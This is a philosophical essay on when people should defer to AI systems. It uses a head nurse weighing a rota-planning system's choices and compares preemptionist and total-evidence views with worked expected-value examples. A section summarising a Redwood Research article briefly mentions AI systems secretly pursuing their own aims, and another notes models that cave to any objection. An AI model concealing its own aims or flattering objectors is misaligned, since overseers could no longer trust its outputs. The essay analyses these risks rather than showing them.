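*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) sets out the definition of authority mentioned earlier. By this definition, the system is a recognised authority on rotas for the head nurse only if she correctly believes it is much better placed than she is to judge them. A fuller version adds that an authority must be able and willing to help the person reach their goal, such as true belief or understanding.

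Each part of the definition limits how far authority extends. A virologist may be an authority on a pandemic for a plumber, but the plumber probably knows more about boilers. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe, but not for a biologist. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. The gap in reliability must also be substantial. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time.

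Some philosophers hold that believing someone to be an authority is enough to make them one. On that account, the hospital's system could become an authority on rotas for the head nurse if hearing about its excellent billing software led her to believe it was one. On Jäger's definition, it would have to actually be much better at rotas than she is.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an authority at all. Rico Hauswald argues that it can, in a functional sense. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), his reason is that people relate to AI systems much as they relate to human authorities, deferring to systems that know more than they do and reason in ways they can't follow. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine reply in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. The head nurse can leave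 this dispute open, because a ward can rely on an accurate thermometer without considering it an expert.

### Letting an authority's judgement replace one's own

Preemptionism, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, calls for the most deference. On this view, the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's own reasons for or against it, rather than being weighed alongside them.

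The main argument for deferring completely is based on track records. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time about whether a patient will be well enough to go home the next day, the head nurse is right 70 percent of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. In 100 cases they will disagree about 34, and the system will be right in 27 of those. If the nurse always adopts the system's answer, she will be right 90 times, but if she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right only 80 times. Raz concluded that people can match an authority's accuracy only by letting its judgement replace their own.

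The argument assumes that she can't tell which seven disagreements she is right about. If she could pick out four of them without wrongly overruling the system in any others, she would be right 94 times. She might be able to do this when she knows something the system doesn't.

Jäger illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who planned a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, he decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor set off without answering, and Bocheński followed. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the trainee had good reasons the instructor hadn't considered. Obeying may still have been sensible, because the instructor knew the route so well, but that doesn't make the trainee's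 calculation worthless.

A person's own reasons can also help when they agree with the authority. Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's opinion together with an independent reason supports a belief better than the opinion alone. In the example of patients going home, the head nurse and the system agree in 66 cases and are right in 63 of them, or 95 percent. If she had discarded her own judgement, she could be only 90 percent confident. Preemptionists object that an authority has probably considered a layperson's reasons already, so the layperson would be counting them twice. The 95 percent figure depends on the nurse and the system making mistakes independently, and their agreement is weaker evidence when they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

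Keren, another defender of preemptionism, argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, and that people who keep weighing their own reasons haven't done so. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so people can partly lower their guard.

### Why a pooled record is not enough

The track-record argument works only if the record covers the kind of question being asked. Suppose the hospital's system answers 900 billing questions and 100 rota questions. It gets 96 percent of the billing questions and 60 percent of the rota questions right, for a total of 924 correct answers out of 1,000. The head nurse would get 70 percent of the billing questions and 80 percent of the rota questions right, for a total of 710.

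The system is far ahead on the pooled record. But if the head nurse defers to it on everything, she will be right 924 times, compared with 944 if she defers on billing and relies on herself for rotas. Her job is mostly rotas, and deferring to the system on those would lower her accuracy from 80 to 60 percent.

A preemptionist can accept all this, because the argument was always about questions of the type at hand. Uneven abilities therefore reduce the number of cases where preemptionism applies, but don't refute it. Someone who couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart would still be right to use the pooled record, since 924 correct answers are better than 710. Billing and rotas are easy to tell apart, but with an AI system people often can't see where one domain ends and another begins.

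### Weighing the system's judgement with other evidence

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that preemptionism is especially risky with AI. A system's general success may lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, which is close to the presumption of unseen reasons. If it gives no reasons for its answer, users who drop their own are left with none. Lange proposes a total-evidence view instead, on which a system's output is one reason among others. Users should still defer by default to a system that is a recognised authority, but they should withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

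- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **A conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **New evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Domain mismatch matters because AI abilities are uneven, so passing tests on billing doesn't show that a system can be trusted with rotas. But a mismatch shows only that nobody has tested the system on this kind of question, and it may turn out to be excellent at it.

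Signs of unreliability must be more specific than the fact that AI systems in general are uneven, or that some robot can't load a dishwasher. The head nurse has such signs if tests found that the system keeps making mistakes on rotas.

A conflicting authority is easier to find where the system is weak, although the weakness itself doesn't provide one. If the system were superb at rotas, hardly anyone would be reliable enough for their disagreement to matter, but if it is only as good as an experienced nurse, any experienced nurse on another ward is reliable enough. A second AI model is a less obvious choice, since models from different companies often make similar errors.

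New evidence can be a reason to question a plan whether the system's abilities are even or uneven. If the head nurse learned this morning that one of the three new nurses is ill, she has a reason to question the night shift no matter how well the system plans, because it drew up the rota yesterday. New evidence may be the most useful of the four grounds when she doesn't know where the system is weak.

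The four grounds don't include the user's failure to see a reason for the system's choice. That failure isn't an independent reason against the choice, and it is often to be expected with a real authority. On a total-evidence view, it should still carry some weight if the user would probably have seen a good reason if there were one. The four grounds work best as a list of things to check before deferring, and they leave out some of the evidence that the total-evidence view includes.

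Lange also thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, so the default of deferring applies to few of them. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, a way to keep checking that accuracy, and some means for users to notice when there is reason for doubt. He thinks some narrow systems for reading medical images come close, if they have been through rigorous clinical trials. For most other systems, the question of withdrawing deference doesn't come up, because users had no good reason to defer in the first place.

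### Heeding without obeying

Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference is that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry about this kind of reliance because good practical judgement takes practice, and people who leave decisions to machines practise less.

The principle of epistemic heed is a proposed compromise in which people would use their own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to the superintelligence's advice. They would first form their own judgement, then try to understand the advice and the data behind it, and then compare the two. Where the superintelligence is clearly superior, they would lean towards its advice.

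A critic can object that thinking over correct advice is wasted effort, since it doesn't make the advice more correct. One answer is that people value more than efficiency, which is why they sometimes walk when they could drive. The principle concerns a perfect superintelligence, so its defenders have to rest their case on the value of exercising judgement. When a system has local weaknesses, thinking over its advice can also catch mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

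Practice matters for accuracy too. If the head nurse stops drawing up rotas, she may in time become as poor a judge of them as the technician who installed the system. Her puzzlement at a rota would then be almost no evidence of a mistake in it, however weak the system was.

### What a system would need before people could defer to it

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers deference on a much larger scale. In its scenario, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks of AI and making strategic decisions. The article mostly sets aside the danger that the systems secretly pursue their own aims, and discusses what else they would need for people to defer to them safely.

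The systems would have to be good at messy conceptual work, at anticipating safety problems and at making strategic decisions where feedback is poor or absent. They would also need what the article calls wisdom, meaning sound ways of forming beliefs when nothing quickly corrects a mistake. A reasonable target is to match the best human experts in these areas, and success in mathematics or programming wouldn't show that a system had reached it. If the ARC Prize Foundation is right that models do best where someone can check answers exactly, these abilities are the most likely to lag.

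The systems wouldn't have to be superhuman at everything, because strengths can make up for some weaknesses. A planner that often overlooks a request for leave could draft a hundred rotas and compare each with the list of requests. But more drafts and checks wouldn't make up for not knowing what makes a shift unsafe. People could also do the parts a system does badly. For example, if AI systems were ready to take over everything except strategy, people could keep control of strategy until later systems improved.

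Redwood Research expects such task-by-task deference to matter well before full deference. In the hospital, the system might forecast admissions while the head nurse assigns the shifts. Deciding which tasks to hand over still depends on tests, which Redwood expects to be useful but not very reassuring, since people can't easily check the most important work. People also can't simply leave a system to fix its own weaknesses, because doing that safely may require the abilities it lacks.

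### What a mistake would cost

Even if the head nurse knew the exact chance that the night shift had a good reason, she would also need to know what a mistake would cost. Suppose that approving a puzzling choice gains 1 if there is a good reason for it and loses 10 if there isn't, while refusing gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance of a good reason, the expected value of approving is:

p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

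This is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

In the earlier example where the system was certainly strong and the person would miss most of its reasons, the chance of a good reason after seeing none was 0.944, so approving was worth about +0.4. When the head nurse allowed a one-in-five chance that the system was weak at rotas and she was a good judge of them, that chance fell to 0.79, and approving was worth about −1.3. She should still believe there is probably a good reason, but she should no longer approve the shift just because the system chose it.

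Her failure to see a reason has little to do with this change. Before she looked for one, the chance was already only 0.82, so approving was worth about −1.0. The general knowledge that AI abilities are uneven can therefore justify caution even when it is too weak to show that a choice is pointless. Jäger similarly allows that who counts as an authority may depend on the stakes, since people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives depend on the answer.

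With different stakes, the head nurse should approve a recommendation even if there is probably no good reason for it. Suppose a system with a poor record recommends testing the ward's backup generator, and she can't see why. If the test gains 10 when there is a good reason for it and loses 1 when there isn't, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a good reason is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

### Options between obeying and refusing

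The head nurse has options besides approving or refusing the night shift. She could ask the system for its reason and approve only if the explanation convinces her. Suppose the explanations convince her for 90 percent of choices that have a good reason and 50 percent of those that don't. She could instead ask an experienced colleague, who would approve 90 percent of the choices with good reasons and only 10 percent of the others. Or she could try the shift once with a senior nurse on call, which halves the gain to 0.5 but cuts the possible loss to 1.

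| Option | Value if the chance of a good reason is 0.94 | Value if it is 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Approve | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| Approve if the explanation convinces her | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Approve if the colleague agrees | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Try it once with a senior nurse on call | +0.4 | +0.2 |

These values don't include the time and effort each option takes. Even so, the colleague's opinion is worth having in both cases, including the one where simply obeying would have been reasonable.

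Asking for the reason takes the least effort, but if she relies on being convinced, it does worse than refusing, at 0.79. Asking would help only if the explanation convinced her of fewer than about 34 percent of the choices that have no good reason. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that people may credit a model with superior understanding when it displays its reasoning, and defer to it more. She would do better to rely only on claims she can check, for example by ringing the nurses who, according to the system, asked for the night off.

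She can also give the system information it may not have had, as Lange suggests, and ask it to reconsider. If it changes the rota when it is told that one of the new nurses is ill, it probably hadn't taken the illness into account. But some models might change their answer after any objection, so she could first test the system with an irrelevant one.

A colleague's approval helps because she can recognise most of the system's bad choices. Another AI model with the same blind spots might approve 60 percent of them, and acting on its approval would then be worth about −0.5. The colleague should also form her opinion before she hears what the system chose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice from AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. "I don't know" would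 be a useful answer here, because the head nurse would then know to ask someone else.

The trial can be worth more than the table shows if the same pattern of shifts is due again next month. If one night is enough to tell whether the pattern works, she can safely approve a working pattern next month and gain another 1. At 0.79, that raises the trial's total value to about 1.0.

But one night may reveal little. If a bad pattern causes visible trouble only one night in ten, a calm trial raises the chance of a good reason only from 0.79 to 0.81, which is still too low for her to approve the shift without the senior nurse. Some choices also have no small or reversible version. The planning director can't put up a 400-bed wing for a month to see whether the hospital needs it, so he has more reason to pay for an independent forecast before building starts.
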